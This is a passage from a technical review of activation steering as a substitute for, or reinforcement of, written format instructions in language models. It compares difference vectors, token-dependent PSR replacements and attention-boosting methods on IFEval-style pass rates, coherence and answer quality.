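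The clues take more work to prepare than a one-line instruction. For each pair of words, GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of clue lists. Filters then remove duplicates, lists that contain either word or a near-synonym, and lists that the model's own activations do not separate well, which leaves about 130. The vector is the average difference in activations at the last token, just before the model gives its guess. Wang and colleagues add it at layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of Qwen 2.5 7B, much earlier than the layers that Stolfo and colleagues use for words.

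The experiment tested 15 target words by having the model complete sentences. For example, Llama completes "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury for safekeeping" without the vector and "bank for safekeeping" with it. GPT-4o rated each completion from 0 to 2 for how far it moved toward the target. The table compares the clue vectors in Llama with a simple alternative, the difference between the two words' input vectors.

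| Sentence suggests | Clue vector | Difference of input vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The target word ("bank") | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| The source word ("treasury") | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| An unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The clue vectors work much better than the alternative and mostly don't affect unrelated sentences. The middle row is the most informative, because a model would usually complete the sentences in the first row with the target word anyway. They were chosen for that reason, so a high rating there is weaker evidence of steering. Where the vector has to replace one word with another, the average of 0.66 is closer to no change than to a clear shift. Averaging the vectors from five source words raised the average to 0.79, and the combined vector reached 0.59 on related words not used to build it.

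These ratings are not comparable with IFEval pass rates, because the sentences stop just where the target or a related word would fit, whereas an inclusion constraint may ask for a word that has no natural place in the response. The method suggests that a ban could steer toward a substitute instead of only away from the unwanted word, for example with a vector from "step" to "stage" in the SAP case. Wang and colleagues did not test it as a ban, and their ratings measure whether the new word's meaning appears, which does not guarantee that the old word is gone. One of their examples for the simpler method, "hospital, where the clinic staff attended to him", contains both words.

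## Why does one vector do less than the written instruction?

One vector probably does less than the written instruction because the instruction changes some tokens of a response much more than others, and often in more than one direction. Averaging also removes details such as the number of bullet points, but this explains little of the gap. Most of the evidence comes from Heyman and Vandeputte, who trained small replacements for written instructions and measured how often the responses passed the IFEval checker.

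### Lost numbers and phrases

Averaging can remove a requested number from a format vector, just as it removes a set closing phrase. Suppose the first activation in a toy model represents whether the answer should have bullet points, and the second represents how many. A request for three bullet points might add (4, 3), and a request for six might add (4, 6). Their average is (4, 4.5), which keeps the shared 4 but matches neither request.

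Five of the 13 instruction types in the format test, counting all languages as one, contain such a detail. They specify a number of sections, bullet points, highlighted passages or words in capitals, or an exact closing phrase. Heyman and Vandeputte recalculated the pass rates, in percent, without these five types:

| Condition | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
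| No instruction, no steering | 7.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Original steering method | 34.0 | 39.9 | 22.5 | 32.1 |
| Written instruction | 67.6 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 85.4 |

The original method scores only 1 to 5 points higher than it does with all types included. In Phi-3, the gap between steering and the written instruction shrinks from 44 to 34 points, but half of that is because the written instruction scores lower. In the other three models, the gap changes by less than two points. Steering therefore falls short of the written instruction by about as much even when the instructions have no detail for the vectors to lose.

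Subtracting accidental passes makes the comparison favor the vectors slightly more, because these passes are rarer without the five types. Steering then produces 58 percent of the written instruction's improvement in Gemma 2 2B, up from 51, and 32 to 44 percent in the other models, up from 24 to 28. Most of the shortfall remains in three of the four models.

Details do matter for the five types. Heyman and Vandeputte give no separate scores for them, but the scores can be calculated from the two sets of averages if all the languages together count as one type. On the five types, the vectors raised the pass rate by only 1 to 13 points over no steering, compared with 19 to 38 points on the other eight. Between 12 and 25 percent of the unsteered responses already passed, probably because chat models often use bullet points and highlighting.

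### What a written instruction does at each token

Heyman and Vandeputte treat a written instruction as a form of activation steering that the model carries out itself. They first have the model write a response with the instruction in the prompt. The model then processes this same response twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt without it. Subtracting the activations at one layer gives a difference for each token i of the response:

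Δᵢ = Aᵢ (with the instruction) − Aᵢ (without it)

Adding Δᵢ to each unsteered activation would reproduce the prompted activations exactly, so a steering method would have to imitate Δᵢ. A fixed vector could do this perfectly if every Δᵢ had the same direction and length.

The second condition clearly fails for personality traits. In Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to be sycophantic strongly changed some tokens of the response and hardly affected others. The change was consistently larger at the ends of sentences and at what Heyman and Vandeputte call branching points, where the reply could become more or less flattering. They saw similar variation for other traits and models.

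This is unsurprising given how a transformer uses its prompt. At each token of the response, the model draws on the instruction through attention, to a degree that depends on that token's activation. In the middle of a word, the instruction may be irrelevant to the next token. The instruction also has less to change once the response is under way, since a model tends to continue in the format it has begun.

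These reasons should apply to formats too, but Heyman and Vandeputte published token-by-token measurements only for personality traits. For instance, nobody has shown that a ban on commas acts most strongly where a comma is likely. For formats, the evidence that an instruction acts more strongly at some tokens than at others comes from comparing how well different trained replacements work.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found uneven timing in another setting. They gave Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters several worked examples of a task, such as finding opposites, and copied the activation at one token into a prompt without examples. The model usually performed the task when the activation came from the colon just before the answer. Activations from most other tokens in the question-and-answer layout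 did not work reliably, although a simple decoder could identify the task from them. A model can therefore carry information about a task at many tokens but in a usable form at only a few.

Two of the 14 simple tasks transferred poorly even when the copied activation came from the colon. Both involved counting items in a list, and the activation recovered less than half of the models' accuracy with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may require the model to track more information than one token's activation can restore. The prompts conveyed the tasks through worked examples, so the results support uneven timing in general more than any claim about format instructions.

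### A push that depends on the token

To imitate the uneven effect, Heyman and Vandeputte designed Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models. A PSR model replaces the activation A at each token with

A + αλ(A)z

where

λ(A) = ReLU(A·w + b).

The vector z is the direction of the push, as in ordinary steering. The vector w and the number b determine its strength at each token. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so some tokens can get no push. The number α scales the whole intervention and is 1 in the format tests.

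The product A·w resembles the calculation attention uses for how much one token draws on another. In effect, w stands in for the missing instruction, and tokens whose activations match w are steered more strongly.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, with z = (0, 1), w = (1, 0) and b = −2. A token at the end of a sentence has the activation (5, 1), and one in the middle of a word has (1, 2). For the first token, λ = ReLU(5 − 2) = 3, so the new activation is (5, 1) + 3 × (0, 1) = (5, 4). For the second, λ = ReLU(1 − 2) = 0, so the activation stays at (1, 2).

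If the written instruction would also add 3 at the first token and nothing at the second, the PSR model imitates it perfectly. The simpler rules do not:

| Rule | Added at the end of the sentence | Added in the middle of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight of 1.5 everywhere | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Same projection of 4 everywhere | 3 | 2 |
| PSR model | 3 | 0 |

The fixed weight is right on average, but too weak at one token and too strong at the other. Stolfo and colleagues use a fixed projection for formats, which has the right value at the end of the sentence but not in the middle of the word.

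Two other methods also vary the steering strength during the response. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) adjusts it at each step based on whether the output is still plausible. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a simple classifier to choose which tokens to steer and sets the strength using the activation's projection.

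### Results for formats

Heyman and Vandeputte trained z, w and b separately for each instruction type, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. They trained on responses that the model had written with the instruction and that had passed the checker. Where enough examples remained, they also removed incoherent responses.

They compared two training goals. One was to match the activations that the written instruction produces, at the steered layer and every later one. The other was to make the model assign a high probability to the response it had written with the instruction, whatever happened to the activations along the way. They also trained versions that push equally at every token, and versions that steer at every layer, with a separate direction for each. These are the percentages of responses that passed without a written instruction, except in the last row:

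| Layers | Strength | Training goal | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Fixed | Likely response | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| One | Varies | Likely response | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| One | Varies | Matching activations | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| All | Fixed | Likely response | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| All | Varies | Likely response | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
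| All | Varies | Matching activations | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
| Written instruction | | | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that timing matters for formats. Both versions use one direction at the same layer, and Heyman and Vandeputte trained them on the same responses with the same goal. Letting the strength vary raised the pass rate by 44 to 53 points.

Surprisingly, the trained fixed vector barely improves on no steering in three of the models, and does worse there than the untrained difference vector. The training procedure may be responsible. During training, the model predicts each token of a response that already has the right format, so it needs little help with most tokens. A strong push at every token would improve a few predictions and spoil many others, so training would favour a weak vector. That vector is then too weak when the model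 has to begin the format by itself. A PSR model avoids this problem because it can push hard at the few tokens that need it. If this is right, the fixed vector's very low scores are partly due to its training, and the 44 to 53 points overstate the benefit of timing alone.

The PSR models also show that a response can pass a test even when the vector has lost the number. By the same arithmetic as before, the single-layer version trained on responses passes 46 to 56 percent of the tests on the five instruction types with details, although neither the request nor the vector specifies the detail. Some of these instructions set only a minimum, so a response with many highlighted passages satisfies "at least three" even if the vector doesn't encode the number three.

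### Steering only the first tokens

Steering a single token can have a lasting effect, which is surprising if a written instruction acts at many points in a response. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. They used ordinary difference vectors and a second steering method in Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

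Two of the five tasks concerned answer format. The models solved mathematics problems step by step and had to give the final answer either in plain text or inside the box command of LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Short steering often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the response, even though it stopped long before the final answer. It also preserved the models' accuracy better.

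Their mathematics suggests how one altered token can stand in for a written instruction. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight aⱼ and a value vⱼ, and outputs the weighted average

o = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ.

Suppose an ordinary token has weight 1 and value 0, and the last token of the request has weight 1 and value 2. Adding an instruction token with weight 2 and value 5 would make an attention head's output (0 + 2 + 10) / 4 = 3. Steering can produce the same output without the instruction by changing the last token's weight to 3 and its value to 4, since (0 + 12) / 4 = 3. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, some change to the last token's activation always matches the instruction's effect on one attention head.

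The match holds for one later token and others similar in the relevant respects, but not for all. Another later token might give the instruction a weight of 0, which would make the prompted output (0 + 2) / 2 = 1. The steered token still has the value 4, so the outputs would agree only if its weight fell to 1/3. A written instruction leaves the original tokens intact and lets each later token weight the instruction separately, whereas steering mixes the instruction into the original tokens.

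Longer instructions are harder to imitate by steering. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch in the attention output tended to grow as Zhu and Zhu added prompt tokens or steered more tokens. The proof applies to a single layer and assumes the surrounding activations are fixed, so it does not show that steering and prompting are equivalent over a whole response.

The results are compatible with Heyman and Vandeputte's account, because steering only the start is an extreme form of uneven timing. Early steering can affect later text because the altered activations remain available to attention, and because the first words may influence the rest. Zhu and Zhu do not separate these two effects. However, steering throughout sometimes produced the required behaviour more often than steering briefly. The clearest drawback of steering at every token in these experiments was lower accuracy, so uniform timing may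 damage the answer more than it weakens the vector's effect.

The format in these experiments applies at only one place, near the end of the response. A ban on commas or capitals gives the model many more chances to fail, and the effect of brief steering may fade before the response is complete. Steering worked better than the written instruction for plain-text answers, while the instruction performed well for boxed ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so only the plain-text instruction has to change what they do by default.

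### More than one direction, and more than one layer

Varying the strength is not always enough. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained the single-layer PSR model to match activations, it passed only 22.3 to 47.5 percent of the tests. In three of the four models, this was within three points of the original method's score in their reproduction. Steering along one direction with better timing therefore brought little or no improvement in those three models when the aim was to copy what the written instruction does inside the model.

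They also report that for several instruction types, training hardly reduced the mismatch in activations. Since a PSR model can adjust the strength at every token, the likely reason is that the instruction changes different tokens in different directions, or that one layer is not enough to reproduce its effect. For personality traits, by contrast, single-layer PSR models trained to match activations did better than those trained on responses in all three models tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the trait scores were 74.7 and 45.0 respectively, at the same coherence as prompting. One direction may approximate the effect of an instruction well for sycophancy but poorly for many formats.

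Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured more directly how much a single shift can do. They gave language models and image-reading models the same texts or pictures with two different prompts, such as a question about a story's topic and one about its emotion. They then looked for a single rule that would turn the activations for the first prompt into those for the second, trying simple rules first and then more flexible ones.

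The simplest rule, adding the same vector to every activation, explained the largest share of the change. But it cannot regroup the stories, because it leaves the distances between them unchanged. For example, two stories about careers may start close together and far from a third about travel. If one of the career stories and the travel story are both sad, a question about emotion may require the career story to move toward the travel story.

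An affine map can do this because it can also stretch and mix the dimensions before adding a vector. It was the first of the rules to come close to reproducing the grouping under the second prompt, and the models' answers improved with it. A more flexible nonlinear rule brought a smaller further improvement. Shifts alone still changed the answers substantially, which is consistent with steering vectors working, but less well than the prompt.

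This evidence applies to formats only indirectly. Cheng and Kriegeskorte changed the question, which a format instruction does not do, so a single shift might work better for formats. They also intervened at one layer and only at the last token of the prompt, so their results do not show whether the direction changes later in the response.

Steering at every layer helps with the second limitation, because a single-layer vector has to supply the instruction's whole effect at once. For personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte separated what each layer adds from what earlier layers added. In some layers, the instruction contributed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question, and these layers alternated with more active ones. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier researchers had found best for steering was the last one with a strong contribution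 or the one just after it. Most of the instruction's effect has presumably built up by that layer.

For formats, the all-layer PSR models trained on responses scored higher than the single-layer ones in three of the four models. They narrowly beat the written instruction in Gemma 2 2B, came within four points of it in Phi-3 and Mistral, and scored 14 points below it in Gemma 2 9B. Without the five types that contain details, they beat the written instruction in every model except Gemma 2 9B, where they scored 78.1 percent and the written instruction scored 85.4 percent.

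Some of these gains came with less coherent text. In Gemma 2 9B, another language model rated the coherence of the all-layer model trained on responses at 82.3 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for the written instruction. The version trained to match activations had nearly the same pass rate and scored 95.1. Matching activations may therefore be worth the effort even when it doesn't increase compliance.

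The all-layer results also weaken the case for timing as the main explanation. Fixed steering at every layer passed 36.9 to 69.2 percent of the tests, and in Mistral it beat both the all-layer PSR model and the written instruction. Later layers may correct some of the bad timing. In Llama 3.2 3B, a fixed sycophancy vector at one layer made that layer's activations less similar to the prompted ones than they were without steering, but a few layers later the steered activations were more similar. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this only for personality traits.

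### A trained direction and a plain difference

Single-layer PSR models reached 54.9 to 66.1 percent after training on responses. This shows that one direction at one layer, with a strength calculated from the activation it changes, can produce most of the written instruction's effect for many formats. It does not show that the plain difference vector already contained the instruction and needed only better timing.

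Training sets z as well as w and b, so it can find any direction that makes the right response likely, including one that the written instruction never uses. This seems to have happened, because the same kind of intervention did much worse when trained to reproduce the instruction's own activations. In a comparison for sycophancy, the plain difference vector was also most similar to the directions from PSR models trained to match activations. PSR models trained on responses may work through a different mechanism.

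A model's behaviour cannot show which direction it normally uses, because different steering vectors can have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) explains why. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where v is the steering vector and J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to the activation. If J maps some direction to zero, adding that direction to v doesn't change Jv. For example, if a toy model's output depends only on the first of two numbers, the steering vectors (3, 0) and (3, 7) work equally well, although they point in very different directions.

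Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this with five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They compared the average difference vector with the direction along which the activations varied most. The two had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet in every case the difference between their effects was small relative to the spread of the scores. This evidence is limited because the measure compares the two vectors with each other and not with an unsteered model, so the difference would also be small if neither vector did much. The algebra is still sound for small pushes, and it is enough to show that a trained vector can work without resembling the model's own representation of an instruction.

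A more direct test would keep the plain difference vector as z and train only w and b. High scores would mean that the original direction was adequate and the timing was wrong. Heyman and Vandeputte trained all three together, so their results cannot separate the effect of the direction from that of the timing. Zhu and Zhu kept a plain difference vector and changed only the timing, and the vector could still control the format of a final answer. But they varied the duration of steering by hand and did not test the IFEval formats on which the original vectors failed.

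## Does the vector help when the instruction is also in the prompt, and what does it cost?

Adding the vector usually makes a model follow a written format instruction more often. In the 2026 reproduction, the pass rate rose by 9 and 12 percentage points in two models and by 1 and 3 points in the other two. Coherence fell most in the two models with the largest gains.

### Why a written instruction may need reinforcement

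Language models tend to stop following an instruction as the text after it grows, which researchers call instruction drift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured it by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to set the model's behaviour, such as "Always reply in French". At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program checked whether the answer followed the system prompt. Over eight rounds, Llama 2 Chat 70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the other copy's, which it had never been given.

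Li and colleagues suspect attention causes the drift. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B, the share of attention on the system prompt fell sharply from one round to the next. A steering vector doesn't fade this way because every token receives it directly. Stolfo and colleagues suggest it could counter drift.

The evidence fits their experiments only loosely, because their test prompts call for a single response and the share of attention in that head stayed almost constant within one response. Attention may also be the wrong thing to measure. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) argues that some tokens attract a lot of attention without carrying anything specific to the prompt, so attention weights are a poor guide to the prompt's influence.

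More recent work confirms that models drift, mostly over texts much longer than an IFEval answer. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, accuracy on a single constraint fell by an average of 26 percent from the first turn to the last. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) tested single responses with up to 500 sections. In the longest task, 100 of the sections had to meet a constraint, and no model produced more than 40 that did.

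In ordinary responses, how well models keep following an instruction depends on the constraint. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models follow a ban on commas but fail to end with a set phrase, probably because the ban applies at every token, while the phrase is due only after hundreds of tokens of other text. Making the instruction more prominent in the prompt helped, with gains of 13 to 21 percent when the task included a long news article.

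### Gains on format

Stolfo and colleagues report that adding the format vectors noticeably improved results in two of the four models when the prompt already stated the constraint. Heyman and Vandeputte repeated this test and also added their trained replacements to the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed, and includes only the trained replacements that learned from successful responses.

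| Condition | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction alone | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| With the vector, original study | 78.6 | 76.1 | 63.7 | 86.6 |
| With the vector, reproduction | 81.7 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| With a trained fixed vector, one layer | 78.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 91.5 |
| With a PSR model, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |
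| With a PSR model, all layers | 82.8 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 87.6 |

In the reproduction, the difference vectors removed a third of the failures in Phi-3, slightly more in Gemma 2 2B, a fifth in Gemma 2 9B and almost none in Mistral. Mistral had the most room for improvement, and even the trained fixed vector raised its score by 16 points, so the problem is more likely its difference vectors or the layers chosen for them.

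The trained fixed vector barely worked without the written instruction but, surprisingly, improved all four models when the instruction was present. This may be because the instruction gets the format started and the vector only has to prevent lapses, which takes much weaker steering. Heyman and Vandeputte describe the gains from combining prompts and steering as consistent. The only exception among their main results is that fixed steering at every layer left Gemma 2 9B half a point below the prompt alone.

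The layer search by Stolfo and colleagues also suggests that a vector can reinforce an instruction that it cannot convey by itself. When the prompt omitted the instruction, the search found no useful layer in any of the four models for the vector for a set closing phrase. When the prompt included the instruction, it found a useful layer in three of the four models for this vector, and also in three for the labelled-sections vector. The prompt supplies the exact phrase, so the vector only has to make the model more likely to use it. This evidence is tentative because the search chose each layer using only eight validation prompts.

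When the prompt included the constraint, the search found no layer in any model where steering helped with titles or set answers. The models already followed these instructions almost perfectly, so steering could improve little. Most of the language instructions needed no steering for the same reason.

### What steering costs

A response can follow the format and still answer the question badly. To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about each base query. For an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency, one question was whether the essay describes the political, social and economic climate of the time. GPT-4o then answered the questions for each response, and the quality score is the share of "yes" answers. GPT-4o did not see the constraint, so the score measures only how well the response handles the request. They ran the evaluation three times and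 averaged the results.

When the prompt contained the format instruction, the vectors lowered the score slightly, except in Gemma 2 2B. Without the instruction, the drop was somewhat larger, but comparable to the drop from adding the written instruction alone. The written instruction is the right baseline because a constraint can make an answer less complete whether it comes from a vector or from the prompt.

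A short answer has to leave things out, which can lower its quality. In 100 Phi-3 responses, the conciseness vector at a weight of 20 lowered the quality score, and so did written limits of one to five sentences. Among the written limits, the shortest lowered the score most. The vector's losses were roughly comparable to those from the written limits.

Steering for word constraints lowered scores the least. The largest average loss was about 0.03, when the researchers steered Phi-3 to include a word that the prompt did not mention. With five questions per response, that is roughly one additional "no" answer for every seven responses. Most individual scores changed by no more than 0.25, or about one question, but a few changed by more than 0.4. The average loss can therefore be small even if steering occasionally ruins a response.

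Heyman and Vandeputte later measured coherence, which is closer to whether the text reads well. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, rated the format responses out of 100:

| Condition | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no vector | 92.4 | 94.3 | 90.5 | 96.6 |
| Vector alone | 86.5 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 96.1 |
| Written instruction alone | 84.6 | 88.6 | 81.5 | 94.8 |
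| Instruction and vector | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 94.6 |

The written instruction alone lowers coherence by 2 to 9 points. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since a judge could find text without commas or entirely in capitals less coherent even if it is otherwise well written.

In Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, the vector alone lowers coherence nearly as much as the instruction alone, but it raises the pass rate much less. In Phi-3, the instruction raises the pass rate by 61 points and lowers coherence by 7.8, while the vector raises the pass rate by 17 points and lowers coherence by 5.9. In Mistral, however, the vectors raise the pass rate by 13 points and lower coherence by less than one point, which is a better ratio than the instruction's gain of 55 points for a loss of 9.

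Adding the vector to the instruction lowers coherence by another 5 points in Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B. In Phi-3, the single-layer PSR models pass more tests than the difference vectors (89.8 percent against 81.7) and score higher on coherence (82.2 against 79.3). In Mistral, they reach a much higher pass rate than the difference vectors, but coherence falls from 80.6 to 75.5.

The two studies differ on which models lose the most quality. Stolfo and colleagues saw more quality problems in Phi-3 and Mistral than in the Gemma models, and suggest that Gemma's longer training may make it more robust. In the reproduction, Mistral loses almost no coherence, while Gemma 2 2B loses about 5 points. The studies use different measures and some different layers, but the reproduction's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Gemma models in general tolerate steering better.

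### How steered responses fail

The average scores include some bad cases of oversteering, in which the text becomes repetitive, incoherent or wrong. Stolfo and colleagues publish three examples from the ten Phi-3 responses whose quality fell the most.

In the first, the user asks for a story in list format about Wan Wan, the villain of a film. With the vector for capital letters active, the response is entirely in capitals. But by item 14 the list has started to repeat itself, with nearly identical sentences that call Wan Wan's redemption "a miracle", then "a teaching", then "a miracle" again. The quality score fell from 1 to 0.4, although the response still passes the format check.

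In the second example, the question is how the thirteen colonies differed from Britain's other colonies in North America. The steered answer correctly names ten of the thirteen but replaces North Carolina, South Carolina and Georgia with Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi. It also contradicts itself by describing each of the three false entries as "not originally a British colony". Only those entries are between asterisks, so the vector may have been the one for highlighted text, although the researchers do not name it.

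The quality score for this answer fell from 0.8 to 0 with steering, but the unsteered answer wasn't reliable either. It calls the other British colonies "the Middle and Southern colonies", which were regions of the original thirteen. GPT-4o's score of 0.8 doesn't reflect this basic error, so the fall makes steering look somewhat worse than it was.

In the third example, a limerick about writing limericks, the steered version reads fairly well but breaks the AABBA rhyme scheme. Its score fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The researchers attribute the drop to a small, arbitrary change in the output. With only five questions, such a change can alter a single response's score a lot.

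The layer search makes some failures more likely because it rewards any response that passes the checker, even one with empty sections. The perplexity filter doesn't catch the states wrongly listed as colonies, because a fluent list of states is not unusually predictable.

### How strong should the vector be?

For word exclusion, subtracting more of the inclusion vector improves compliance but lowers quality. In Phi-3, Stolfo and colleagues found a similar gradual trade-off with and without the written ban, but compliance started higher with the ban. Because both measures changed smoothly, a developer could choose how much quality to give up on average, though an individual response could still fail abruptly.

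Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) study this trade-off in more detail in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers toward a topic, a sentiment, toxic language or simpler wording, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. None of these targets is an exact constraint, and the vectors came from contrasting texts or topic descriptions, not from instructions. But they computed each vector as an average difference in activations at the last token and added a fixed multiple of it, λ, to the residual stream.

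For simpler wording, another language model rated 250 summaries at each strength on a scale from 0 to 1:

| λ | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Adding half the average difference simplifies the summaries as much as steering can, with almost no loss of quality. Above a λ of 1, the summaries get worse without getting any simpler.

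A vector can achieve the same effect at a lower strength when the prompt asks for the same property. In Gemma 3 12B, Braun and colleagues moved the average sentiment by about 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, using a steering strength λ of 0.5 with a matching prompt and about 1.5 with the vector alone. They conclude that combining the vector and the prompt gives the strongest control and, at moderate strengths, the best balance between control and quality.

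The benefit of combining the two comes from using a weaker vector, because at equal strength the combination can do more damage than the vector alone. With a small Qwen 3 model steered toward a topic, adding the prompt made the summaries less similar to human-written ones than using only the vector did, especially above a λ of 1. Prompts alone hardly affected quality, and in the larger models they controlled the summaries about as well as steering did. Adding a vector therefore makes the most sense for small models, or when a prompt alone has not been enough.

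Strong steering can also make a model invent facts that suit the target. One article reports criticism of Finnair over its statements about flying through Ukrainian airspace. A small Llama model, steered with a positive-sentiment vector at λ = 1.5, wrote instead that people had praised the airline for reassuring its passengers.

Braun and colleagues had people count how many summaries in samples of 25 contradicted their source. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the count rose from 4 without steering to 9 or 10 with sentiment steering at a λ of 1.5 in either direction. With readability steering, it rose to 5 or 7. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 1 to 3 or 4 with sentiment steering, and to 2 with steering toward more complex wording. The samples are small, but they suggest that steering generally makes such errors more common.

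They also tried leaving a token alone if its activation was already further toward the target than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the control. The formula that Stolfo and colleagues use for format instead pulls such a token back to the average.

### Strengthening attention to the instruction

Another way to reinforce a written instruction is to make the model attend to it more. Li and colleagues used this method to reduce drift and got a better balance between stability and performance than by repeating the system prompt before each message. Unlike an instruction vector, the method has no effect on a base query, because it works only when the instruction is in the prompt. Whoever applies it must also specify which words in the prompt are the instruction.

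Kang and Kim compare three such methods in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*. An attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens, and each method shifts weight toward the instruction:

- PASTA, from 2023, first tests which heads help with a task. In those heads, it then multiplies the weight on everything except the instruction by a small number, 0.01 by default. If the instruction had 10 percent of the weight, its share rises to about 92 percent once the weights again add up to 1.
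- SpotLight, from 2025, raises the instruction's share to a target, 30 percent by default, whenever it is lower.
- DIRECTER, which Kang and Kim introduce, multiplies the instruction's key vectors by 100. A token's key determines how well it matches what a later token is looking for.

In Kang and Kim's GSM8K-Format test, Llama 3.1 8B solves a school-level word problem and gives the solution and answer in JSON. The test scores the format and the answer separately. The table's last column gives the percentage of IFEval prompts for which the model followed every instruction.

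| Method | GSM8K-Format: format | GSM8K-Format: answer | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 79.2 | 82.7 | 73.5 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 98.9 | 87.1 | 74.8 |
| PASTA, default setting | 99.2 | 48.1 | 66.7 |
| PASTA, tuned | 98.9 | 62.7 | 76.5 |
| SpotLight, default setting | 98.8 | 38.0 | 59.7 |
| SpotLight, tuned | 95.4 | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| DIRECTER | 99.1 | 86.9 | 78.8 |

With PASTA's default setting, the model nearly always writes valid JSON but solves fewer than half the problems. The method emphasises only the formatting instruction, so the heads it changes probably attend very little to the problem.

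Too much attention to the instruction can make the model worse at following it. At their default settings, PASTA and SpotLight both score below the plain prompt on IFEval. In one example, the user asks for a blog post about public transport and tells the model to repeat the request first. With PASTA, the model only copies the instruction to repeat the request.

DIRECTER avoids most of this damage by checking each token before accepting it. It first calculates the next-token probabilities without steering, then again with steering at every layer. It accepts the steered model's most likely token only if the unsteered model gives that token at least half the probability of its own most likely token. Otherwise, it halves the number of steered layers, keeping the most influential ones, and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the unsteered prediction.

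Suppose the unsteered model gives "To" a probability of 0.5, an opening brace 0.3 and "JSON" 0.05. The threshold is 0.25, so DIRECTER would accept a switch to the brace but reject a switch to "JSON". If "To" had a probability of 0.8, no other token could reach the threshold of 0.4, and DIRECTER would save time by not steering. The test also helped when Kang and Kim added it to PASTA and SpotLight. With it, the PASTA model repeated the user's request and went on to write the blog post.

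The size of DIRECTER's advantage is uncertain. Kang and Kim gave PASTA only about 10 examples for choosing its heads, where its developers used up to 1,000, and they wrote their own version of SpotLight because its code was not public. Adding worked examples to the prompt did as well as DIRECTER on GSM8K-Format but not on IFEval. By GPT-4o mini's scoring, DIRECTER completed the underlying task in 91.7 percent of IFEval responses, compared with 84.8 percent for the plain prompt. When ten people rated responses to 50 of the prompts, the gap was much smaller, at 85.9 against 84.0 percent. DIRECTER also generates text about 16 percent more slowly than the unsteered model and takes about a second longer to begin.

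These results can't be compared directly with those for instruction vectors, because Kang and Kim used a different model and all of IFEval, not just the format prompts. They also did not test their check on difference vectors. The check might prevent some of the repetition and false statements when the prompt states the constraint. For a base query, however, it would usually block the vector, because a model that has not been asked for JSON gives an opening brace a very low probability.

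## Can vectors for several constraints be used at once?

Vectors for two constraints can work at the same time, but the direct evidence comes from two pairs of constraints on one model. Stolfo and colleagues added each vector at its own layer of Phi-3, and compliance with both constraints improved for each pair. Later, larger studies either train input tokens instead of using difference vectors, or combine languages with attributes such as humour, which this report does not count as constraints.

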